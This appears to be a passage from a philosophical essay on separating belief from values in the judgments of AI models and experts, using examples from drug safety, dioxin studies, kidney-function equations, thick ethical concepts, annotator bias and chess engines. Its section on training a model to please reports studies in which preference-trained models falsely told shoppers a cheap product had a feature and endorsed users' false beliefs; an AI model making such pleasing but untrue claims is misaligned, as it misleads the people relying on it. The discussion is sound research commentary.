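Suppose our hospital asks its AI model and a panel of pharmacologists whether a new painkiller leaves the kidneys unaffected. Both put the probability that it does at 0.93, and both must either assert the claim or stay silent. Let a false assertion cost $c$ times as much as a missed truth. The treatment threshold carries over, with an assertion in place of a drug, so asserting the claim is better when

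$$p > \frac{c}{c+1}.$$

If the model's assertions reflect a cost ratio of 9, its threshold is 9/10, or 0.90, and it asserts that the painkiller doesn't affect the kidneys. If the panel's ratio is 19, its threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, and it writes that nobody has established this. The model and the panel hold the same belief and differ in how they weigh the two possible mistakes, but a doctor who reads both will probably think that one of them has got a fact wrong. The panel may have good reason to be stricter, since thousands of doctors will rely on what it writes.

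Matching verdicts can be just as misleading, because they can hide a disagreement about the facts. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.91 with a threshold of 0.90 for asserting it, while a panel assigns it 0.99 with a threshold of 0.95. Both would assert the claim, although the model's estimate of the chance of a kidney problem is 9% and the panel's is 1%.

The hospital should therefore compare probabilities before it compares verdicts. It can also give the model the panel's threshold and see whether the model still makes the assertion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes instructions of this kind for testing models. The model is told to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. The penalty is 9 points at $t = 0.90$ and 19 at $t = 0.95$,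 so a model that follows the instructions and is 0.93 confident would answer at the first threshold and decline at the second.

Models don't necessarily respond like this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues report that models they tried to train to follow such targets didn't learn to behave differently from one target to the next. They propose a training method intended to fix this.

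Asking for the probability separately is simpler, but the scale has to be fine enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top level runs from 0.9 to 1.0, so models at 0.93 and 0.97 would both pick it, even though only the second is above a threshold of 0.95.

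A bigger difficulty is that experts often publish only their verdicts. A panel that says "Nobody has established this" could be 93% sure and very cautious, or 50% sure and not cautious at all. Publishing the votes wouldn't help much, since seven members who were each 93% sure could vote unanimously against asserting the claim.

The hospital also can't get the probability that a drug affects the kidneys from a statistical test alone. When researchers test at the 5% level, they accept false alarms for 5% of the drugs that have no effect. Suppose 10 of every 100 painkillers affect the kidneys and the test detects 8 of them. It will also flag 4.5 of the other 90 on average, so the chance that a flagged drug affects the kidneys is 8/12.5, or 64%.

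If the panel's members can't or won't give their probabilities, the hospital can still work out how cautious they would have to be to share the model's belief and stay silent. If the model's probability is 0.93, they would have to consider a false assertion, say, 15 times as bad as a missed truth, which is believable. If it is 0.9999, they would have to consider a false assertion about 10,000 times as bad. That is hard to believe, so the panel and the model probably do disagree about the drug.

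### Values in the data

Jeffrey's solution assumes that nobody has to weigh one mistake against another before the data reach the scientist. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that somebody usually does. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. A strict significance level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, which leads to weak regulation and more risk to the public. A lax level does the opposite and burdens industry with needless rules. Researchers could reduce both kinds of error by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

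A striking example is a 1978 study of dioxin in rats by Richard Kociba and others at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have read its slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original paper, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and reported a consensus when four of the seven agreed. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

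Values can change such a count even when two pathologists agree about the probabilities. Suppose ten borderline slides each have a 40% chance of showing a malignant tumour. A pathologist who thinks a missed tumour and a false alarm are equally bad will call a slide malignant only if the chance is above 50%, and will report no tumours. A colleague who thinks a missed tumour is twice as bad will use a threshold of one third, and will report ten. Both would expect about four of the ten slides to be malignant, but neither reports that number.

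If pathologists don't know which rats received dioxin, a lenient or strict one will treat all the groups alike. Douglas favours such blinding where it works. It could not solve the problem in this study, because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver and the pathologists could tell which slides they were looking at. Most of the borderline cases came from the higher-dose groups.

Scientists then had to interpret the counts. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which could mean that small doses are safe. But each group had only about 50 rats. If the dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, the chance that none of the 50 got it would be $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the US.

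Douglas is right that published data contain decisions of this kind, and later readers often can't undo them. But that doesn't show that scientists have to make them. The pathologists could have given a probability for each slide, and the toxicologists one for each theory of how dioxin acts at low doses. This would apply Jeffrey's advice earlier in the process and remove much of the problem, but not all of it, because nobody can assign a probability to everything that might have gone wrong in a laboratory. Researchers have to take something for granted, and it makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would do more damage.

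A difference in probabilities can come from a hidden difference in values. A model that learned from the 1978 counts and a panel that relies on the 1990 counts would give different probabilities that dioxin causes cancer. They would disagree in belief, but perhaps only because two groups of pathologists had different attitudes to borderline slides.

### The kidney-function equation

The estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is a more familiar case. Measuring how well a patient's kidneys filter blood is burdensome, so doctors usually estimate it with an equation from the level of creatinine, a waste product. They use the result to diagnose kidney disease, set doses of many drugs and decide who is eligible for a transplant.

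Yu and colleagues point out several value choices in this equation. Its developers chose accuracy as the main aim and had to decide how to measure it and how much error was acceptable. Most of the original data came from Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well the equation would work for many other groups. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result by race, recorded as Black or non-Black. The adjustment, meant to bring the estimates closer to direct measurements, raised Black patients' estimated kidney function. In 2020 major hospitals began to object that this could delay transplants and treated race as a biological category. A national task force later recommended an equation refitted without race to balance performance and equity.

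Suppose a hospital considers patients for a transplant when their eGFR falls below 20. A model trained mainly on older records gives a Black patient's eGFR as 21, and the kidney specialists, using the new equation, give it as 18. Both figures estimate the same quantity, so this is a disagreement in belief. A direct measurement would show which is closer for this patient.

That measurement wouldn't settle which equation the hospital should use for everyone. One equation might have a smaller average error, while another might spread its errors more evenly between groups or mistakenly keep fewer people off the transplant list. Someone who thinks a late transplant is much worse than an early referral has a reason to prefer the equation that causes fewer late transplants. But she shouldn't treat that preference as evidence that anyone's kidneys work badly.

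### Wanting a claim to be true

Douglas makes the same distinction. She thinks values can legitimately play an indirect role, when scientists consider what would follow from a mistake, but should not act directly as evidence, as when a pathologist sees a tumour because he wants to see one. She follows Hempel in insisting that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is always a bad argument.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether values have changed someone's estimate or only their threshold for acting on it. Suppose two pharmacologists, Ines and Paul, both dread giving false reassurance about a painkiller. Ines puts the probability that it leaves the kidneys unaffected at 0.93, but she won't say that it does unless the probability reaches 0.95. Paul's threshold is 0.90, but his dread leads him to discount the favourable studies until his estimate drops to 0.88. Both stay silent.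 Now a physician whose patient is in agony and can't take any other painkiller asks them for their estimates. She can combine Ines's 0.93 with her own view of the stakes. If she does the same with Paul's 0.88, she counts the danger twice, because his dread has already lowered his estimate. Values do harm when they enter an estimate that other people will use, even if the values are admirable.

There is evidence that people reason as Paul does, but it's hard to interpret. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, even though the researchers swapped the studies' methods between participants. The students' values may have distorted how they weighed the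 evidence. However, the two sides also began with different beliefs about deterrence, and it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts what you already have grounds to believe. The experiment shows that people judge evidence by their existing position, but not whether the belief or the attitude is responsible.

Similarly, some of the change in the rat liver counts could be due to new categories for liver abnormalities that pathologists adopted in the 1980s, so who paid for each reading may not fully explain the difference.

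### Training a model to please

Researchers can compare an AI model before and after training, and many developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) notes that people comparing answers judge them overall and may ignore factual errors. If they prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date to a dull one with the right date, training will make the wrong date more likely. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) tries to correct this by labelling whether each answer is factual.

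Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect in a simulated shop, where a model helps customers who can see only the prices. A customer asks for a feature, such as 5G on a phone. The model has been told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that it doesn't, or told nothing about it. The table shows how often a small Llama model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training to satisfy users.

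| What the model had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also examined whether training had changed what the model believed. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave each answer as its belief. They calculated a "Bullshit Index", $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when they are almost unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training. They conclude that training had mainly made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

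If they are right, this kind of training works less like Paul's dread and more like a sharp drop in the threshold for asserting something. It also shows that a threshold can be illegitimate. Training lowered it because customers were pleased to hear that the cheap phone had 5G, without accounting for the harm to them of finding out later that it didn't. But the models were small and old by 2026 standards, and the belief measure rests on the assumption that a multiple-choice answer expresses what a model believes better than its sales talk does.

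Similar effects have appeared elsewhere. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the warmth training described earlier raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, and that the models were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user sounded sad. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on emotional or practical reactions could change which beliefs a model endorsed about the self.

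In *Value Drifts* (2025), three common preference-training methods, applied with two popular sets of preferences, barely changed the stances on topics such as abortion that models had acquired from earlier training. That study measured values and Liang's measured factual claims, so both results could hold for the same model. A hospital that checked only its model's values after an update might miss a change in the model's factual claims about drugs.

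Values can also leak into a model's judgments without any preference training. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many models' judgments of whether a sentence was grammatical depended partly on whether its content was moral, and that this happened just as much in models that had been through no such training. The judgments improved when the researchers removed part of the models' internal activity. This is closer to Paul's mistake, since moral content has no bearing on grammar. (Words that describe and evaluate at once are a separate difficulty.)

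The hospital can test its model for both problems by changing the prompt. If the hospital tells the model that a false assertion about the painkiller would be disastrous, the model may reasonably decline to give a verdict, but its probability should stay at 0.93 unless it finds more evidence. If the hospital tells it that the surgeon is hoping for good news, neither the probability nor the verdict should change. A higher probability would mean that the surgeon's hopes had affected the estimate. If the probability stayed at 0.93 but the model became more willing to reassure him, the fault would be in what it was prepared to assert.

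## Why do concepts such as "cruel" or "harmful" resist the split?

A hospital can ask its AI model how likely a painkiller is to raise a patient's creatinine, because people can read the blood test the same way, whatever they think of the result. It is harder to ask how likely a drug is to be harmful, because "harmful" describes what the drug does and also counts against using it. People who agree about everything it does may still disagree about whether the word fits.

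Imagine a new sedative for people with dementia who are often agitated. In trials, patients who took it cried out and hit their carers half as often as patients on a placebo. They had no more falls, strokes or deaths, but they talked to their visitors half as much. A hospital's AI model and its clinicians accept all these results, but the model calls the drug harmful and the clinicians say it isn't. If we try to sort their premises into facts and values, the trial results are clearly facts, but it isn't clear where "the drug is harmful" belongs.

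### Thick and thin concepts

Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thick concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage, describe as well as evaluate, whereas thin ones, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, calling an act selfish may imply that it is bad, but not every bad act is selfish. The person must also have put their own interests first.

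Williams said that thick concepts are both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether they apply depends on what the world is like, and when they do apply, they often give someone a reason to act. Samuel Scheffler objected that many concepts, including fairness, consent and well-being, are hard to classify as thick or thin. "Harmful" probably belongs with these. It can describe floods, laws and drugs, while "cruel" applies only to something with a mind.

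### From "offensive" to "rude"

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some evaluations follow from plain descriptions. She thought that people would contradict themselves if they accepted that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but denied that it is rude. Because calling a remark rude condemns it, her argument threatens David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is".

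The usual reply to Foot uses words that many people find objectionable, such as "lewd". If her inference is valid, "this is an overt sexual display" should likewise entail "this is lewd". If "lewd" also entails "bad in some way", anyone who accepts that a carnival dance is an overt sexual display has to condemn it. But plenty of people accept that description without condemning the dance, and they don't contradict themselves. At most, they have to accept that it is "lewd" in a neutral sense, perhaps in scare quotes. R. M. Hare made the same point against Foot using ethnic slurs, arguing that someone can agree that a man is German without having to despise him.

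Foot answered that refusing to call the dance lewd doesn't make it false that it is lewd, just as someone who hates the word "prune" and insists on saying "dried plum" still has a prune on his plate. So the reply to her argument doesn't quite refute it, but it does show that the argument works only if condemnation is part of what "rude" means, and not something that speakers usually add.

An inference like Foot's looks weak for the sedative anyway. The inference would be that the drug is harmful because it stops patients doing something they could do before. But a general anaesthetic stops patients doing almost everything, and few people would call it harmful for that reason. Adding "for longer than the patient's good requires" would exclude the anaesthetic, but only by bringing an evaluation into the description.

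### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that this problem is general. He asks us to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to learn which actions the community's word for it applies to. If the word's meaning were a description plus a pro-attitude, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude, and predict how the community would use the word in new cases. McDowell thinks the outsider couldn't do this without at least trying to make sense of what the community admires. If so, no purely descriptive term picks out the same actions.

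The outsider doesn't have to share the admiration. Williams, who took up the argument, thought an anthropologist could predict the use of such a word by grasping its evaluative point "imaginatively". Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, complains that nobody has clearly explained how this imaginative grasp differs both from accepting the evaluation and from learning a descriptive equivalent.

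The variety of kind acts gives McDowell some support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes examples such as shovelling snow for a neighbour, adopting a stray cat and standing up to someone's bully. Telling the truth can be kind, and so can telling a white lie. It is hard to say what these acts have in common without using "kind" or another evaluative word, though "benefits others for their own sake" is a fair attempt.

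Hilary Putnam made a similar case about cruelty. "Causes deep suffering" fails as the descriptive part of "cruel" because it covers acts that aren't cruel and leaves out some that are. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics, but they weren't normally being cruel. And a person who debauches a youngster to stop him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

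Hare denied that the outsider would fail. A man who doesn't value kindness can still notice which people others call kind, see that a new person resembles them, and predict that others will call her kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare needs to prove that the resemblance is descriptive but only assumes it. Yet Blomberg also finds McDowell's argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often, because its defenders haven't justified the intuition about the outsider that it rests on.

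A language model is an imperfect test of the intuition. It can apply "kind" to new stories, and nobody has to suppose that it admires kindness. But unlike McDowell's outsider, it learned from text written by insiders, full of praise and blame, and may use patterns of approval to decide what counts as kind. Jonathan Dancy suggested something similar to this test in 1998, when he argued that neural networks show how a natural creature could learn a concept whose instances share no descriptive feature. A better test would be to find and suppress whatever activity in the network tracks approval, then see whether the model still sorted new acts into kind and unkind as people do. If it did, Hare would have some evidence for his view.

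If McDowell is right, the hospital's clinicians can agree with the model on the trial results and still be unable to divide "harmful" into a further fact and the weight given to it. To learn what the model counts as harmful, they would have to understand why it thinks those things matter.

### Blackburn: descriptions and tones of voice

Separabilists think that the description and the evaluation in a thick word such as "cruel" can be separated. Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, compares thick words to "fat" said with a sneer, where the word describes a person's size and the tone expresses contempt. On his view, "cruel" and "courageous" also have a descriptive core, since we know roughly what sort of behaviour each one refers to.

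Separabilists argue that the word doesn't fix the attitude, because the attitude can change with the context. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. "Lewd" is usually a criticism, but someone can complain that a carnival wasn't lewd enough. These examples aren't decisive, because the change may come from an ironic use of the word or from "not enough". Phrases like "not enough" can add an evaluation to a purely descriptive word, as when a colour sample is called "too red".

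Blackburn doesn't need every such word to have a descriptive core, and he accepts that an outsider might never find one for "funny" or "gross". McDowell had argued that non-cognitivists who admit this will struggle to explain how people who use such a word are making a judgment rather than just venting a feeling. Blackburn answers that moral judgment needs only a modest kind of consistency. We should worry if we react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them, but the things we react to in the same way needn't form a single natural kind. For example, people can laugh at both puns and pompous men falling over without having to explain what the two share.

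He also thinks criticism requires that separation. Men who call adult women "cute", he says, are responding with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening manner. To object to this, we have to be able to identify the manner without endorsing the admiration. A critic of the clinicians could make the same complaint about "settled", a word that nurses might use to describe the sedated patients as quiet and to invite approval of their quietness.

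On Blackburn's view, the hospital would list the sedative's effects and then ask how each side reacts to them. If the model applied "harmful" to unrelated effects, the list would be long and untidy, but each reaction would still be to some fact on it.

### Elstein and Hurka: evaluations inside the description

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, argue that McDowell attacked only the simplest kind of analysis. They accept his claim that nobody can work out what an interesting thick concept applies to without making evaluations. But they deny that this makes the concept indivisible, and they offer two patterns of analysis to show why.

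One suggested analysis only partly specifies a concept's descriptive content. On this analysis, to call a distribution of goods just is roughly to say that it is good and that some unspecified features it has as a distribution make it good. Helping a stranger can't be "distributively just" because it isn't a distribution. But the meaning doesn't specify whether the relevant features are equality or reward according to merit. An egalitarian and someone who believes in reward according to merit can therefore share the concept but disagree about which distributions are just, because they disagree about what makes distributions good.

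The other pattern puts a thin evaluation inside the description. Roughly, an act is courageous if the person accepts harm or danger for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and the act is good for that reason. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth more than the evil of their deaths. Someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is merely foolhardy. As McDowell says, an outsider who knew the risks but not which goals were worth them couldn't tell these cases apart.

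Elstein and Hurka use this to answer Putnam. If cruelty is causing some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it, the old surgeons weren't cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The debaucher is cruel even if the victim feels no pain, because the loss of a great talent is an evil, or at least deprives the victim of a great good.

McDowell's defenders can reply that this gets the order wrong, because we first judge whether an act was courageous and then conclude whether its goal was good enough for courage. People may sometimes find out that way. But it seems more natural to say that the Spartans were courageous because Greece was worth defending than the reverse. The worth of Greece also matters to many decisions that have nothing to do with courage.

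We can analyse "harmful" along these lines as "bad because it leaves someone with less of something that is good for them". In the dispute over the sedative, how far conversation falls is then a factual premise. Whether conversation is good for a patient who forgets it within minutes, and how its loss compares with the relief from agitation, are value premises. The hospital can separate these premises, but it can't settle all the facts before making any value judgments, because it needs some idea of what is good for patients to know which effects to look for. For example, a trial that didn't count conversations would have missed the effect most important to the model's assessment.

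### Väyrynen: the evaluation in the background

Pekka Väyrynen (2013) thinks the overall evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning. When someone calls a show lewd, the main point is that the word applies to the show. The speaker also takes it for granted that lewd things tend to be bad in a certain way, and listeners pick this up because most people who use the word think so.

His evidence comes from people who see nothing praiseworthy in sexual restraint and so dislike the word "chaste". They won't say "Isolde is chaste", and they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence claims that she is. If the praise were part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, denying or questioning the sentence should remove it. Their reluctance suggests that the praise comes from the background. It also seems possible to say that Isolde is chaste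 while leaving open whether that is a good thing.

Brent Kyle has a rival explanation. Someone who thinks that nobody can truly be chaste, because restraint isn't a virtue, has a good reason not to ask whether Isolde is chaste. The question implies that she might be. Saying that she "isn't chaste" also tends to suggest that she is "unchaste", much as "isn't happy" suggests "unhappy". A view that makes the evaluation too easy to remove also has trouble explaining why "That was cruel, and not bad in any way for it" sounds close to a contradiction.

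Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter (2020) tested how people reason with such words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that people can't cancel the evaluation as they can an ordinary hint, such as the hint that you won't come when you answer a party invitation with "I have to work". They also found some evidence that the evaluation is easier to cancel with positive words than with negative ones. Väyrynen's view can accommodate the first result, since he doesn't treat the evaluation as an ordinary hint. The second is awkward for most theories, which assume that positive and negative words work alike.

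Väyrynen's view makes it easiest to separate belief from attitude. "The drug is harmful" would be a factual claim about loss or injury, and the disapproval would be a separate attitude that usually comes with it. Doctors do sometimes talk this way when they say that chemotherapy harms healthy cells and recommend it anyway, but this shows only that something else can outweigh the harm. It would be much stranger for a doctor to say that the damage to healthy cells wasn't bad in any way, so "harmful" is a less convincing example for Väyrynen than "chaste".

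### Three explanations of the sedative dispute

The model and the clinicians may disagree because one side has missed a fact. They agree on every measured effect, but the trials counted conversations without recording why patients had fewer of them. The model may expect that the quiet patients want to talk and can't, while the clinicians assume they are content. The hospital could ask the patients who can still answer, or watch how the others behave when visitors arrive. If the model withdraws the word "harmful" after learning that the patients are content, the dispute was about a fact.

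The model and the clinicians may instead weigh the same loss differently. Both regard less conversation as bad for the patient, but only the model thinks this outweighs the relief from agitation. In that case, both verdicts should depend on the size of the loss but change at different points. The model might call the drug harmful once conversation falls by 30%, and the clinicians only once it falls by 80%.

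Or the clinicians and the model may have different concepts of harm. If the clinicians use "harmful" only for effects they would record as an injury or illness, they won't apply it even to a drug that silences patients completely, though they might still refuse to prescribe that drug. A clinician who says "It isn't harmful, but I would never give it to my mother" is probably using the word more narrowly than the model. The hospital should therefore compare what each side recommends as well as what it calls harmful.

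McDowell would add that a different concept needn't come with a different definition. Suppose the model also objects to early bedtimes, single rooms and badly adjusted hearing aids. The clinicians may not see what connects these to the sedative until somebody points out that they all cut people off from company. After that, they could predict the model's verdicts fairly well without agreeing with them. Elstein and Hurka could describe the same discovery as learning that the model counts company as a great good, but the hospital would have the same conversation under either description.

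### Is it only a dispute about a word?

If the two sides only use "harmful" differently, they may have nothing left to argue about. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with a story by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people see this, they have nothing more to discuss.

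Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by barring the disputed word and its synonyms, then asking whether the parties still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. If the model and the clinicians still disagree about whether to prescribe the sedative when they can't say "harmful", their dispute wasn't just about the word. If they agree on when to prescribe it and what to tell families, it probably was. A dispute can also be partly verbal, when the parties disagree partly because one uses the word more narrowly and partly because they weigh the considerations differently.

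A variant of the test replaces "harmful" with two terms. "Harmful-1" means "causes injury or illness", and "harmful-2" means "leaves someone with less of what is good for them". The clinicians may readily agree that the sedative isn't harmful-1. Whether it is harmful-2 depends on what is good for patients, so they continue to argue about that.

Chalmers allows one exception, which he thinks applies only to very basic concepts. If people have only one moral word, say "good", and have to give it up, they may be unable to state a real moral disagreement. The exception matters for McDowell, because if cruelty can't be broken into parts, then barring "cruel" should also leave people unable to say what they disagree about. But they can usually still argue over whether a man enjoyed his victim's fear, or whether a punishment was worse than anyone deserved. This favours the separabilists a little,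 though McDowell could say that these substitutes capture only part of the dispute. Not everyone accepts this kind of test, and Daniel Cohnitz notes that some philosophers dispute whether drawing distinctions is enough to detect or resolve a verbal dispute.

Even a verbal dispute may be worth having. As Chalmers says, a philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture", but whether a community counts an act as torture may greatly affect its attitude to that act. Stevenson's *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) describes how people exploit this. A persuasive definition changes what a familiar word describes while leaving its emotional force largely intact. For example, a speaker who admires an uneducated but imaginative man announces that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. His listeners already respect culture, and he hopes they will transfer that respect to the man. Words such as "true"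 and "real" often signal a persuasive definition. The sedative's manufacturer tells the hospital nothing new about the drug if it says that real harm means an injury that needs treatment, and neither does the model if it writes that the real harm is losing touch with the people you love.

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree by using it. Suppose one speaker says waterboarding is torture, using the word for any deliberate infliction of severe suffering to get information. Another says it isn't, reserving the word for pain on the scale of organ failure or death. Both may be right in their own sense of the word, and they may agree about exactly what waterboarding does. But each is also advocating a way of using "torture", which matters because people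 treat whatever they call torture as close to forbidden. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

The hospital's dispute may also be of this kind. If its rules require doctors to warn families about harmful effects, the loss of conversation goes on the form if it is called a harm, but may not if it is called a side effect. The model and the clinicians could agree about the drug and still disagree about what belongs on the form. This is a disagreement in attitude, although it looks like one about the meaning of a word. Facts also bear on it, such as whether families stop reading warnings when they are longer.

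### Measurements with values in them

The trial results, treated so far as plain facts, often depend partly on value judgments. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Anna Alexandrova (2018) uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgment. For example, researchers can test the claim that long commutes reduce well-being with surveys and statistics, but first they have to decide what well-being is. People who think it consists of pleasure will measure something different from people who think it consists of getting what one wants.

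This differs from inductive risk, which concerns how much evidence to demand for a claim. The value judgment in a mixed claim helps determine what the claim is, so it would remain even if perfect evidence removed the risk of a mistake.

Suppose the sedative trial reported quality of life as an average of two scores out of ten, one for calm and one for conversation. Calm rises from 4 to 8, and conversation falls from 6 to 3. With equal weights, quality of life rises from 5 to 5.5. If conversation counts double, it falls from about 5.3 to 4.7. A model and a clinician who both accept that "the drug improves quality of life by half a point" have accepted equal weights, perhaps without noticing, so the hospital should ask for the separate scores.

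Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, because people want to know what makes lives go better and not just what changes a score. She recommends that researchers state their value judgments openly, check whether they are controversial and, if they are, consult the people affected. For the sedative, that would include families and those patients who can still say what they enjoy. If researchers also reported the components, readers who reject the weights could apply their own, though somebody would still have to choose which components to measure.

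### What happens when people apply the labels

Developers often train models on labels such as "toxic" or "aggressive" that people have applied to examples. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people apply such labels differently when a rule depends on them. One group answered questions about what was in a picture or a comment, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without hearing about any rule. Another group learned that a block of flats banned aggressive dogs and judged whether each dog broke the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone in the first group reported a banned feature.

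This group's answers implied more violations than the direct judgments did. The gap ranged from about 8% for photographs judged against a dress code to about 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the answers to the factual questions also found too many violations.

People seem to call a dog aggressive more readily when the label has no consequences. They may mean something weaker by "aggressive" when no rule is involved. Or they may make the same estimate of the dog's temper in both cases but demand more evidence before getting its owner into trouble, which would be inductive risk again. Some may also think that a dog is aggressive but that the rule shouldn't apply to it. The labels alone don't distinguish between these explanations. If developers trained the hospital's model on side effects that people had ticked as "harmful" in a list, it might call the sedative harmful more readily than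 clinicians who know that the word could keep a patient from getting the drug.

People also differ from each other in what they judge toxic. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked Americans of varied backgrounds and politics to rate how toxic online posts were. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The ratings of a widely used automatic toxicity detector also matched some groups' views better than others'.

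All three explanations of the sedative dispute could apply here. A rater who doesn't know how speakers of African American English use a certain word may falsely believe that a friendly post is a threat. Another may understand an insult and not mind it. A third may count any swearing as toxic, even between friends. If a developer combines their ratings into one label by majority vote, a model trained on it will learn what most raters called toxic, but the label won't contain the reasons they disagreed. To find out, the developer could ask raters separate questions about what the writer meant, whom the post would hurt and whether a website should remove it.

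## Why do strategic judgments resist the split?

Whether one chess move is stronger than another can depend on how much the player values a draw. This claim should still be easier to split into belief and attitude than the claim that a post is toxic, because chess players agree on what counts as a win, a draw or a loss. Suppose move A wins 40% of the time, draws 30% and loses 30%, while the more cautious move B wins 15%, draws 80% and loses 5%. Tournaments usually give one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so A is worth 0.40 + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.55 points and B is worth 0.15 + (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.55. If the player values a draw at slightly more than half a win, B is better, and if slightly less, A is better.

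| Value of a draw | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A player who must win the last round to take the title might value a draw at 0.4 or less and should choose A, while one who only needs a draw should choose B. So an AI model that calls A the stronger move and a grandmaster who prefers B may still agree on every probability. "A is the stronger move" combines a forecast with a preference, just as the expert's weak opening in Stevenson's example could come from a belief about the move or from charity towards the novice.

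A strategic judgment is about which course of action serves a long-run aim when others respond and results come late or never. Chess is an easy case because the rules fix the scoring and a game usually ends the same day.

### What chess engines mean by contempt

Chess programs, or engines, have to express their evaluations as numbers. According to *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), early versions of the engine Lc0 counted a draw as half a win, so they predicted only an expected score. They would have rated A and B as equal. Since July 2019, Lc0's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, which lets a player apply her own value for a draw.

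Some engines also have a setting called "contempt", meant for games against weaker opponents. The developer Marco Costalba added it to Stockfish in October 2012, according to his note on NextChessMove, a site that tests versions of the engine. The setting made Stockfish score certain draws below zero, so that it would avoid them where possible. Lc0's version works differently. In an example from *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, a contempt of 100 makes Lc0 recalculate the chances for a Black player rated 2800 and a White player rated 2700, which raises Black's chance of winning.

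Stockfish's setting changed what a draw was worth, while Lc0's setting changes the forecast, but both can lead to the same move. If a draw is worth 0.4, the engine plays A. If a draw is still worth 0.5 but the opponent is weaker, A might average 0.65 points (50% wins, 30% draws, 20% losses) and B about 0.59 (20% wins, 77% draws, 3% losses), so the engine again plays A. Someone who sees only the move can't tell which setting produced it, for the same reason that Dora's physician couldn't tell two models apart by their advice.

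An engine's user can look up the setting, but even that may not show whether a number expresses a preference. A draw against a weak opponent is still worth half a point in the tournament, but an engine may value it less, probably because the stronger player expects to win if she plays on. An engine that models its opponent as equally strong will underestimate that chance. Lowering the draw's value roughly makes up for the error, so the lower value is a correction to a forecast. Lc0 (2023) presented its contempt feature as part of an effort to make predictions more realistic.

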